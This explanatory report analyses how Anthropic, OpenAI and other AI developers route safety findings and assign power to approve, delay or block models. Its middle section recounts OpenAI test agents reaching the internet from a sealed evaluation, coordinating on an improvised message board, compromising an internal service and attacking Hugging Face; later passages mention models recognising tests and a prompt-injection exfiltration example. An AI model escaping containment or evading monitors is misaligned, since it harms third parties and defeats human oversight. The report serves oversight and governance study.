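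At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final Risk Report unredacted. Before July, the company had promised this to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information important to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share that widely as the company grows. Having 200 readers is still a real safeguard, because executives who play down a result have to expect that some readers will know better. The safeguard would be stronger if the policy guaranteed that the people who ran the tests were among the 200, which it does not. Because these readers receive the final text, any objection they raise comes after the approval.

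### When an outsider must review the report

Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or soon will, plausibly because of automation, and the causes seem likely to speed it up further. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the LTBT can each determine that a report is significantly redacted.

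The LTBT can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if these conditions are not met. Anthropic gave it this power in April 2026, and the LTBT had not used it when The Next Web covered the August report.

The compulsory review's weak point is that it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its models. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Well-informed parties can evidently disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its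 policy. If the activated part is the threshold for automated research, Anthropic can no longer publish a heavily redacted Risk Report on those models without an outside review.

Reviewers need significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and must understand how such tests can mislead. An organisation whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies should not do the reviews, and no reviewing organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same ban applies to the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation, who also may not have a relative, partner or housemate working at Anthropic. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

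Anthropic shows the external reviewers everything the law allows, but it may divide the report's sections among several organisations, in which case perhaps no outsider reads the whole argument. The reviewers assess the redactions, whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning holds. They also identify where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They may publish anything except confidential information.

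Anthropic must send the report to the external reviewers within one week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. Anthropic does not have to wait for their comments before using a model that depends on the report's approval. If the two executives approved a report and sent it to the board on 1 September, the reviewers could receive it on 8 September and publish their comments on 8 October, when the model might have been in use for more than five weeks. Anthropic hopes to have the external review finished before the board and the LTBT begin theirs, and may later require this.

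A reviewer who finishes late can still cause a company to withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards, and a hurried review may miss problems that a slower one would find. But a review that arrives five weeks after an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, can only show whether the decision was wise. A company could keep the 30 days for most steps and delay irreversible ones until the review is finished.

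In practice, reviews have taken longer. METR published its doubts about the early warning threshold on 5 November, 113 days after the date to which they applied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published two weeks earlier, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), which should shorten reviewers' wait for documents.

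Giving reviewers more access may not give readers more information. For the study of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may justify withholding the details from the public, but it does not justify withholding them from the directors, who should ask the reviewers for the full version.

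### What OpenAI's committees and government testers receive

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives the most complete information. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, staff send the group one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, and the group can ask for deeper testing before it makes a recommendation. Other employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. At Anthropic, a large group receives the full text without having to ask, so a tester there is more likely to notice if someone has changed the meaning of a result.

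The directors are further removed from the test results. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that company leaders would brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can also demand reports from them. Under the 2023 framework, directors were to receive the safety documents automatically. The power to demand reports is useful when the committee already suspects a problem. But if the briefing raises no suspicion, the committee will not know what to ask for, and the briefing comes from the people whose decision it oversees.

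Government testers get access to the model itself. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the UK AI Security Institute non-public details of its safeguards and versions of its models with some of those safeguards removed. It also said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

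Government testers do not rely on the company's account of its own results, and they may know more than its staff about weapons or espionage. But they seldom see the whole decision file, and they may not know which warnings the company's staff have raised or what the executives plan to do with the model next. Their findings also go to the company, where employees may summarise them like any other result. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule requiring a government tester's findings to go straight to its directors. Each company could easily arrange for the chair of its board to receive a copy of the tester's first report.

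### A warning that took eight weeks to arrive

Everything above depends on someone recognising a finding when they see it. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff saw signs of a serious problem, but nobody connected them.

Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that by 26 May the agents had reached the internet and an internal team had noticed. The team also saw an agent using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A few days before the attack, the agents overloaded an internal file service and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging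 Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the outage and found that the agents had compromised the service.

The main attack began on 8 July, 11 days after the June alert, but OpenAI still did not connect its tests with the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Another internal alert came on 19 July. On 20 July, 55 days after 26 May, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

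The staff on call in June had to decide whether to stop one evaluation. If they knew only about the message board, letting the evaluation run may have seemed reasonable. Agents that could both coordinate with each other and reach the internet were much more dangerous, but only someone who knew both facts could see that. No published account shows that the staff on call knew what the other team had seen in May. An ordinary reporting chain would not have helped, because it carries the results of planned tests, and nobody had planned to test whether the agents would escape.

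A company can set up a separate channel for reporting such sightings. Any employee who sees a model do something it should not be able to do would record it in a single log, and someone outside the testing teams would read the log every day and look for related entries. The stop authority would regularly receive a list of cases, including those staff had closed as harmless. A large laboratory produces so many odd events that the important ones can be hard to pick out at the time, and Axios quotes OpenAI's explanation that the early signals stood out "with the benefit of hindsight". But some events, surely including a model reaching the internet from a sealed test, are rare and clear enough to pass on every time.

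The 30-minute rule for alerts, which OpenAI introduced after the incident, cannot replace such a log because it covers only what the monitors are set to detect, and the warning in May came from people.

METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident for OpenAI, covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. They studied the attack in depth, but not the earlier weeks in which staff had seen the signs and did not act on them. The public account of those weeks comes mainly from OpenAI and may be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that the agents had been testing Hugging Face's defences since 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event of that date, but researchers told Reuters that the activity appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described. A board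 that commissions such a review should have it start with the earliest sign that anyone on the staff remembers.

### What a trial's monitoring committee sees

In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians from outside the company reviews results while the trial is running. A separate statistician sends the committee tables that compare patients who take the new drug with patients who do not. The company and the treating doctors do not see these tables, because early results might change how they run the trial. The committee then recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial.

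The committee agrees in advance how strong the evidence must be to stop a trial, and it sets a stricter standard for each check because repeated checks make a mistaken stop more likely. If a drug had no effect, and the committee checked the results five times and stopped whenever it saw a difference that chance produces only 5% of the time, it would stop about 14% of such trials by mistake. AI developers who test a model repeatedly during training face the same problem, and few publish how they correct for it.

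Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, is an example of the arrangement working. All of the roughly 15,000 patients took an established drug, and half also took torcetrapib. On 30 November 2006 Pfizer's chief executive praised torcetrapib to investors. Two days later the monitoring committee told the company that 82 patients taking it had died, against 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer did so that day and gave up the drug.

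About 1.1% of the patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 0.7% of the others. No doctor could have noticed that difference among their own patients. If the groups were equal in size and the drug had no effect on deaths, chance would split 133 deaths this unevenly less than one time in 100. The committee could see the difference because it had all the deaths in one table and got the data without going through anyone with a commercial interest.

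An AI company could copy that direct line. A team of embedded evaluators, for example, could send its tables to the LTBT or the SSC at the same time as to the executives. The company could not copy the secrecy, because developers produce the test results and need them to build the model and fix its faults. AI tests also lack a measure as clear as a count of deaths in two randomly chosen groups. Testers have to argue about what a result means, and the developer's staff, who know the model best, will usually take part.

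The monitoring committee could only recommend stopping the trial, but drug regulation also gave its recommendation weight. Pfizer needed regulators' approval to sell torcetrapib, and they would have seen the same deaths. In most places, an AI company that received such a recommendation could still release its model.

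## Assigning the power to approve, delay or block inside a company

In most places no regulator enforces the safety advice that an AI company receives, so the company has to decide which of its own people can act on it. It can give people the power to approve, block or delay a step. If a step needs someone's approval, that person can stop it by doing nothing, whereas someone who can only block it must act before it goes ahead. Someone with the power to delay can hold the step for a fixed period or until staff have met a condition. The leading companies usually divide these powers rather than give all three to one person.

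### Who could hold the power

The chief executive is the obvious candidate to hold stop authority, because he or she can halt a launch quickly, controls the staff and budget needed to carry out the stop, and cannot easily claim afterwards that someone else decided. A chief executive can also put testing ahead of a launch while raising money, as Dario Amodei did when he delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and for the company's place among its rivals, and in the hardest cases will be the one who wants to go ahead. If nobody else can stop a launch, the company has no working stop authority in those cases. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the internal use of models that can automate AI research, and recommends that all developers adopt controls strong enough to keep even a chief executive from getting around the rules on such use.

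A safety officer works on the problem full time, knows where the tests are weak and can decide within hours. If something goes wrong, everyone knows whose decision it was. But the officer is an employee, and a chief executive who can dismiss the officer or cut the safety team's budget can make it very hard for the officer to refuse approval. The company can remove part of that pressure by letting only the board dismiss the officer. The officer's own attachment to the work is harder to deal with, since someone who helped to design the safeguards may be slow to find them inadequate.

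A staff committee is less vulnerable to one person's blind spot because specialists in security, biology and alignment read the same evidence. But it makes decisions more slowly, and its members are harder to hold to account because each can assume that a colleague has checked the difficult part. The members also work under the executives whose launch they are reviewing.

A board committee has more authority because the board can dismiss the chief executive. But directors meet only occasionally, and they learn about the models mainly from the executives they oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues connect this dependence with principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when one party acts for another and knows more than the party it serves. They point out that boards depend on executives much as governments depend on AI companies, and that the better-informed side may also have stronger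 reasons to proceed. A board committee is therefore better suited to decisions that allow several days for reading, such as whether to publish a model's weights, than to stopping a training run that must end the same day.

An outside trust faces less commercial pressure than people inside the company but has less access to the evidence. If it can only elect directors, it may need months to change the company's course. It could stop a launch much faster if its approval were required, but the trustees would need the full report and their own experts to read it.

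Dividing the powers makes sense because these strengths lie with different people. Staff close to the work can order short halts, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and an executive can approve ordinary steps. Someone the chief executive cannot dismiss should be able to block irreversible steps.

Requiring a second person's approval blocks more dangerous models but also holds up more safe ones, and it adds little protection unless that person is free to refuse. Suppose two people each fail to recognise a dangerous model one time in five and wrongly refuse a safe model one time in ten. If both must approve and they judge independently, a dangerous model gets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, compared with 20% for one person. They also hold up a safe model 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time, compared with 10%. If one of them works for the other and both have read the same summary, their judgements are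 not independent, and the 4% rises back towards 20%.

### Anthropic: two executives approve, then inform the board

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) the "ultimate determination" about a risk assessment and the plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) learn of the decision afterwards, except in marginal-risk cases that need their approval.

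The RSO's job has grown since 2023, when its description covered only implementation and reporting. The RSO now approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources. The RSO also interprets the policy in doubtful cases, receives reports that staff have broken it and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it.

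Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive wants to proceed and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) does not. Its wording could mean that both must approve, which would give the RSO a veto, or that the chief executive's view prevails, which would make the RSO an adviser who also signs. The policy also does not specify who appoints the RSO, who can dismiss the RSO or whether the board would learn of a disagreement. If the RSO objected in private and then gave way, the papers sent to the directors might not mention the objection.

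The policy also contains two promises to delay work, each tied to what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such arguments, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic does not say who judges whether the evidence is clear or strong enough. The RSO's power to interpret the policy suggests that the RSO would at least take part.

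Anthropic's rules only partly cover internal deployment. A Risk Report must include an internally deployed model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks, through misalignment or automated research, than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any model Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Research leadership reviewed the testers' recommendation before the company lifted its restriction on internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) may also have approved lifting the restriction, but Anthropic does not define which decisions are "relevant" enough to need the RSO's approval.

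About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer might find that the board never received the internal criticism, or that fewer than 200 employees got the full Risk Report. Such findings are valuable because rules don't protect anyone if staff routinely skip them. But the review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer does not judge whether a model was safe enough to release or whether the RSO should have refused. The auditor at Tarn Labs did the same kind of review and found that everyone had followed procedure.

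The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result of this yearly check. Its detailed conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers of Risk Reports do not expressly cover the procedural reviewer.

A review can go further without punishing people for bad luck. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, after a serious failure, reviewers ask whether the people responsible disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. An auditor could ask the same questions each year about a sample of decisions that turned out well. The auditor would count a launch as a failure if nobody had answered a serious warning, even if the launch caused no harm.

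### OpenAI: staff advise, the chief executive decides, directors can reverse

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, describes the company's decision process in an appendix. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, request more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited deployment. The group can also recommend waiting, but OpenAI asks it to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

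The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. As in the 2023 version, leadership can also decide without the group. If the chief executive designates someone, outsiders may not know who approved a launch.

The SAG itself approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a particular model. Deciding coverage could matter more than making a recommendation, because the SAG never reviews a model outside the framework. But leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, so it can decline to reappoint a member whose decisions it dislikes.

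OpenAI's directors can intervene after leadership has decided. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also describes a power to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. OpenAI sets no time limit, so a delay could last indefinitely. However, the update says the SSC exercises this oversight "along with the full board", so it is unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the other directors disagreed.

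The appendix also sets no waiting period between leadership's decision and the launch. If executives approve a Tuesday release on Monday, the directors have one day to hear about it, read the evidence and vote. If the company publishes the model's weights at launch, a later reversal would come too late.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also has the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee severe risks for European purposes. OpenAI Ireland provides the company's models in the European Union. The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen if OpenAI Ireland's directors wanted to hold back a model that the Foundation's directors were willing to release. It refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment.

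OpenAI's two frameworks cover some internal deployment. The *Preparedness Framework* covers agents used only by staff if those agents substantially advance the frontier. It also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with "High" cyber ability, the level below "Critical". Critical models also require safeguards during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Under this framework, OpenAI can approve a model for continued development and internal use, but the framework does not specify who gives that approval.

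Some of this may change. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its newer safeguards together, but it gave no date. Constantin (2026) called the plan a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Two weeks after the August announcement, it concluded that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), and it released the model two days later, on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

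An OpenAI post in November still mentioned both the SAG and the SSC, but anyone relying on the April 2025 appendix should check whether the company has replaced it.

### How twelve companies' rules compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had seven possible scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision. One researcher first assessed the governance rules, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

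Governance counts for a quarter of the total score. It covers who makes decisions, who challenges them, and the role of auditors and the board. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by G42 of the United Arab Emirates at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Microsoft scored 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median was 20%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal by adopting what others already had. The team discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's second place.

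The companies did much better on the governance criterion that covers rules for deciding whether to go ahead with development or deployment. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 each scored 75%, while xAI and Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, scored 10%. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for clear conditions and for stating who decides. A company can score well without giving anyone the power to contradict its chief executive, and Tarn Labs might well have scored 75%. On the separate criterion for having people who challenge management's decisions, no company scored above 50%, and seven scored 10% or less.

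The scores measure only what companies published, so a company with strict but unpublished internal rules will score poorly, while one that breaks its published promises may still score well. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The scores also don't measure the quality of a promised process, so a company could earn credit for hiring an auditor who lacked the skill or independence to find problems.

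Companies have also changed their frameworks, so the scores are partly out of date. The team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. The February 2026 rewrite kept the RSO, the LTBT's oversight role and the yearly procedural review but dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, so the 49% is not a score for the current policy. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and contrast this with changes that Google DeepMind and xAI made in 2025 without clear justification.

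In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind named three councils that might take part in a decision about a model. In version 3.0, it replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still decide, but readers can no longer tell which body has the power to stop a model, or ask that body why it approved one.

Microsoft was much clearer about responsibility. Its 2025 framework delegated authority over risks to designated senior executives, and the company received the highest score of the twelve for stating who owns a risk. Giving an executive ownership of a risk makes that person accountable, but it does not give anyone else a veto. Microsoft also received the highest score for internal audit, although the team could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only compliance.

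In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code requiring that its models never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues support that rule but point out that it doesn't specify who controls the shutdown mechanism or who decides to use it.

In 2025 Meta referred to a leadership team and promised to stop development if its safeguards failed. The promise applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it might not apply if another company had a similar model. xAI made a weaker commitment, writing that it "may" temporarily shut a system down completely if the risk was "material and unjustifiable". Between February and August 2025 it also replaced "would" with "may" in several other commitments. Someone at xAI can presumably order a shutdown, but this wording doesn't require anyone to do so.

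The table below shows the six companies' arrangements. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are based on the study of their 2025 frameworks, and "not reported" there means the study's results give no clear answer. Those companies may have changed their rules since then.

| Company and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Is internal deployment covered? | Is any use of the power on record? |
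|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues and usually outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | Possibly the RSO; board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | Partly: models that could pose significantly greater risks | Delays ordered or announced by the chief executive; no reported refusal by the RSO, board or LTBT |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Board, by reversing a decision; SSC with the full board, by delaying a release | Partly: some internal agents, large-scale use of models with High cyber ability, and Critical models in development | Several pauses in 2026; who ordered them not published |
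| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | Not reported | An unnamed "governance function" | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Not reported | Designated senior executives | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta, 2025 | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

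### Testing whether the power is real

A table like this can list a power that nobody could use in practice. To guard against this, Rosenbacke and colleagues check for a named owner, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. They do not accept a committee or a job title as the owner. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops may mean that supervisors are alert or that earlier checks are poor. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

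They invite anyone to apply the test. It is most useful for examining the power to stop something the chief executive wants to do, because there is little doubt that Sam Altman or Dario Amodei could delay a model he was worried about.

At OpenAI, the directors hold that power. In 2024 the company announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Naming him only partly meets the requirement, because he chairs a committee and the appendix gives the power to reverse decisions to the whole board. OpenAI announced the power to delay a release on 16 September 2024, and the current wording on reversals dates from 15 April 2025.

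OpenAI has disclosed how long some of its pauses lasted, but not how many of the SAG's recommendations leadership rejected or how many launches changed because a director objected. The pauses of 2026 do not show that the board or the SSC can impose a stop, because OpenAI has not published who ordered them. Safety drills might have shown this, but in April 2025 OpenAI gave them lower priority than continuous attack testing, which can show that a safeguard works but does not give directors practice in overruling an executive.

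At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the clearest candidate for the person with the power to approve, delay or block training and release. The policy identifies the RSO only by title, though only one person holds that title, so it would be easy to replace with a name. The May 2025 version already gave the RSO the power to approve relevant decisions, and the current wording took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic has not published how many plans the RSO has refused or changed.

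Anthropic has held models back. Amodei, its chief executive, ordered the extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and announced that training of the next model would be delayed until at least January. Neither public account describes the RSO or the board overruling him. These delays are evidence about his judgment, but they do not show whether anyone at Anthropic could stop him.

Neither company passes on what it has published, but the powers may still affect decisions. An executive may drop a risky plan because the RSO or a director is likely to object, and this leaves no record of a refusal. A count of decisions that changed after a challenge would capture some of these cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also accept a plain statement that nobody has yet used the power, which either company could easily publish.

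The same paper found no laboratory that has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. Anthropic is a partial exception, because the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust could refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk. But Anthropic's own experts draft that report, and the policy does not specify who judges how heavily it relies on that argument. If the riskiest launches always required the trust's approval, the trust's power would not depend on that judgment.

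As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a published governance map that lists who holds each power, who can override that person, and which body must be told about an override. A company can create one without waiting for a law or for its competitors. To complete its map, Anthropic would have to settle what happens when the chief executive and the RSO disagree. OpenAI would have to state who ordered the pause after 20 September, and whether the SSC can hold back a release without the rest of the board.

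## Choosing expert members and a voting rule

Directors who can block a launch must be able to recognise which launches to block. When OpenAI restructured, Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, published terms that let the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The terms give this power to the committee itself, which suggests that it can act without the rest of the board. Because a model that meets the thresholds can still be halted, members cannot simply compare a test score with a limit and must also judge how much weight to give it.

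### What members must be able to judge

Testers can report only what a model did for them, and an attacker may get it to do more. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Members therefore need to know how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had and whether anyone tested a version without its trained refusals. They should also ask how long the testers had, because a low score after a few days' work may be due to the schedule. In 2025 the newsletter Obsolete cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days.

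Because a model may recognise a test, testers can set the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work. They can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this evidence is getting weaker. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies and warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak had been investigating why staff had become less able to monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. If testers report that they found nothing suspicious in a model's written reasoning, members now have to ask how much of its actual reasoning the text still shows.

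A member judging a safeguard has to think like someone who wants to get round it. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, gave the example of an agent that comes across malicious text on the internet and accidentally sends data to an outsider. A filter that refuses dangerous questions would not prevent this, because the user never asked one.

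Members must also notice what nobody tested. Before OpenAI's September training run, a member with network security experience might have asked who had checked that the model could not reach the live internet. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team for such questions, based on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which tries to show how the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations could fail.

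### Who counts as an expert

Few people can judge all of this, so a stop authority needs members with different expertise. At least one should have run evaluations of frontier models, another should have attacked or defended computer systems for a living, and someone has to understand the statistics. The body will also need advice from specialists on dangers such as biological weapons.

A distinguished career in AI research does not guarantee these skills. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. Familiarity with the concepts strongly predicted how the experts perceived the risk. This makes it hard to choose members, because the people who know the subject well may be the ones who were already worried. They might catch more dangerous models but also object to more safe ones.

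Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical experts full membership and a binding vote. In 1945, four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the US president on atomic energy, but their recommendations were not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, is a better precedent. The president appoints up to five members, whom the Senate must confirm. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. AI risk is a younger field, and its leading figures disagree about who would belong on such a list.

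Choosing the wrong members can end a board before it starts work. Google appointed two controversial members to its external AI council, and employees petitioned for their removal. Google shut down the council one week after announcing it (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*).

OpenAI has tried two kinds of membership on the SSC. The original committee, formed in May 2024, included five of the company's own technical leaders, among them the heads of preparedness and security. They knew the models well but would have been reviewing their own work. That September OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent committee of outside directors. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* lists Kolter, the technology entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Only Kolter worked mainly in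 AI research, so the others probably had to rely on him for questions such as whether testers had drawn out a model's full ability.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, added a second specialist, Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and describes the figures as subjective. Every member starts with some view of the risk, and Christiano's colleagues at least know his, though an executive might call him prejudiced. Kolter also now has someone on the committee who can tell him when he has misread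 a test.

### Time, staff and the right to order tests

Experts of this kind usually have other jobs. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Christiano was still a senior adviser at the government's testing centre, according to the announcement of his appointment. Schuett and colleagues found no external AI ethics board that seemed to require full-time work. The board at Axon, a police equipment maker, held only two official meetings a year. Full-time members would understand the company better, but few qualified people are free to work full time.

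A director who gives the work one or two hours a week would need one and a half to three weeks just to read the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Part-time directors can therefore judge a hard case only if somebody else has prepared it. If the executives' staff prepare it, they may slant it, intentionally or not, as Schuett and colleagues warn.

The obvious remedy is for the committee to hire and direct a few full-time analysts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

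When analysts find that the evidence cannot answer the question, the committee needs the right to order another test. That right is worth little unless the committee can also choose the tester and hold the model until the result arrives. Schuett and colleagues doubt that outside experts hired by a board would add much, since a company open to an audit would commission one itself. That is a fair objection to repeating an audit, but a weaker one when the directors want to investigate something the executives did not. A more serious worry in the same paper is that other teams may work less carefully once they know a board will check their work.

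### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's first framework made the Preparedness team responsible for testing models for severe risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (Engadget, 2026) quotes a statement that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for its earlier story and wrote that, as it understood it, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

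Senior staff in existing teams at OpenAI now have responsibility for separate subjects. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the reason was "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (Calcalist, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*). OpenAI had already moved in this direction in July, when it merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

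Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture. Integration has advantages, because a biologist working beside the model's developers will hear of a new ability early and know how to test for it. But some dangers come from a combination of abilities. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and evading monitors might look acceptable to two specialists who each study only one. OpenAI's reply partly answers the objection, since Jain receives all the reports. Jain still needs time and staff to combine them, and will find it harder to insist on bad news if the same vice-president is also responsible for the research results.

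Staff had trouble following OpenAI's safety work even before the change. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it.

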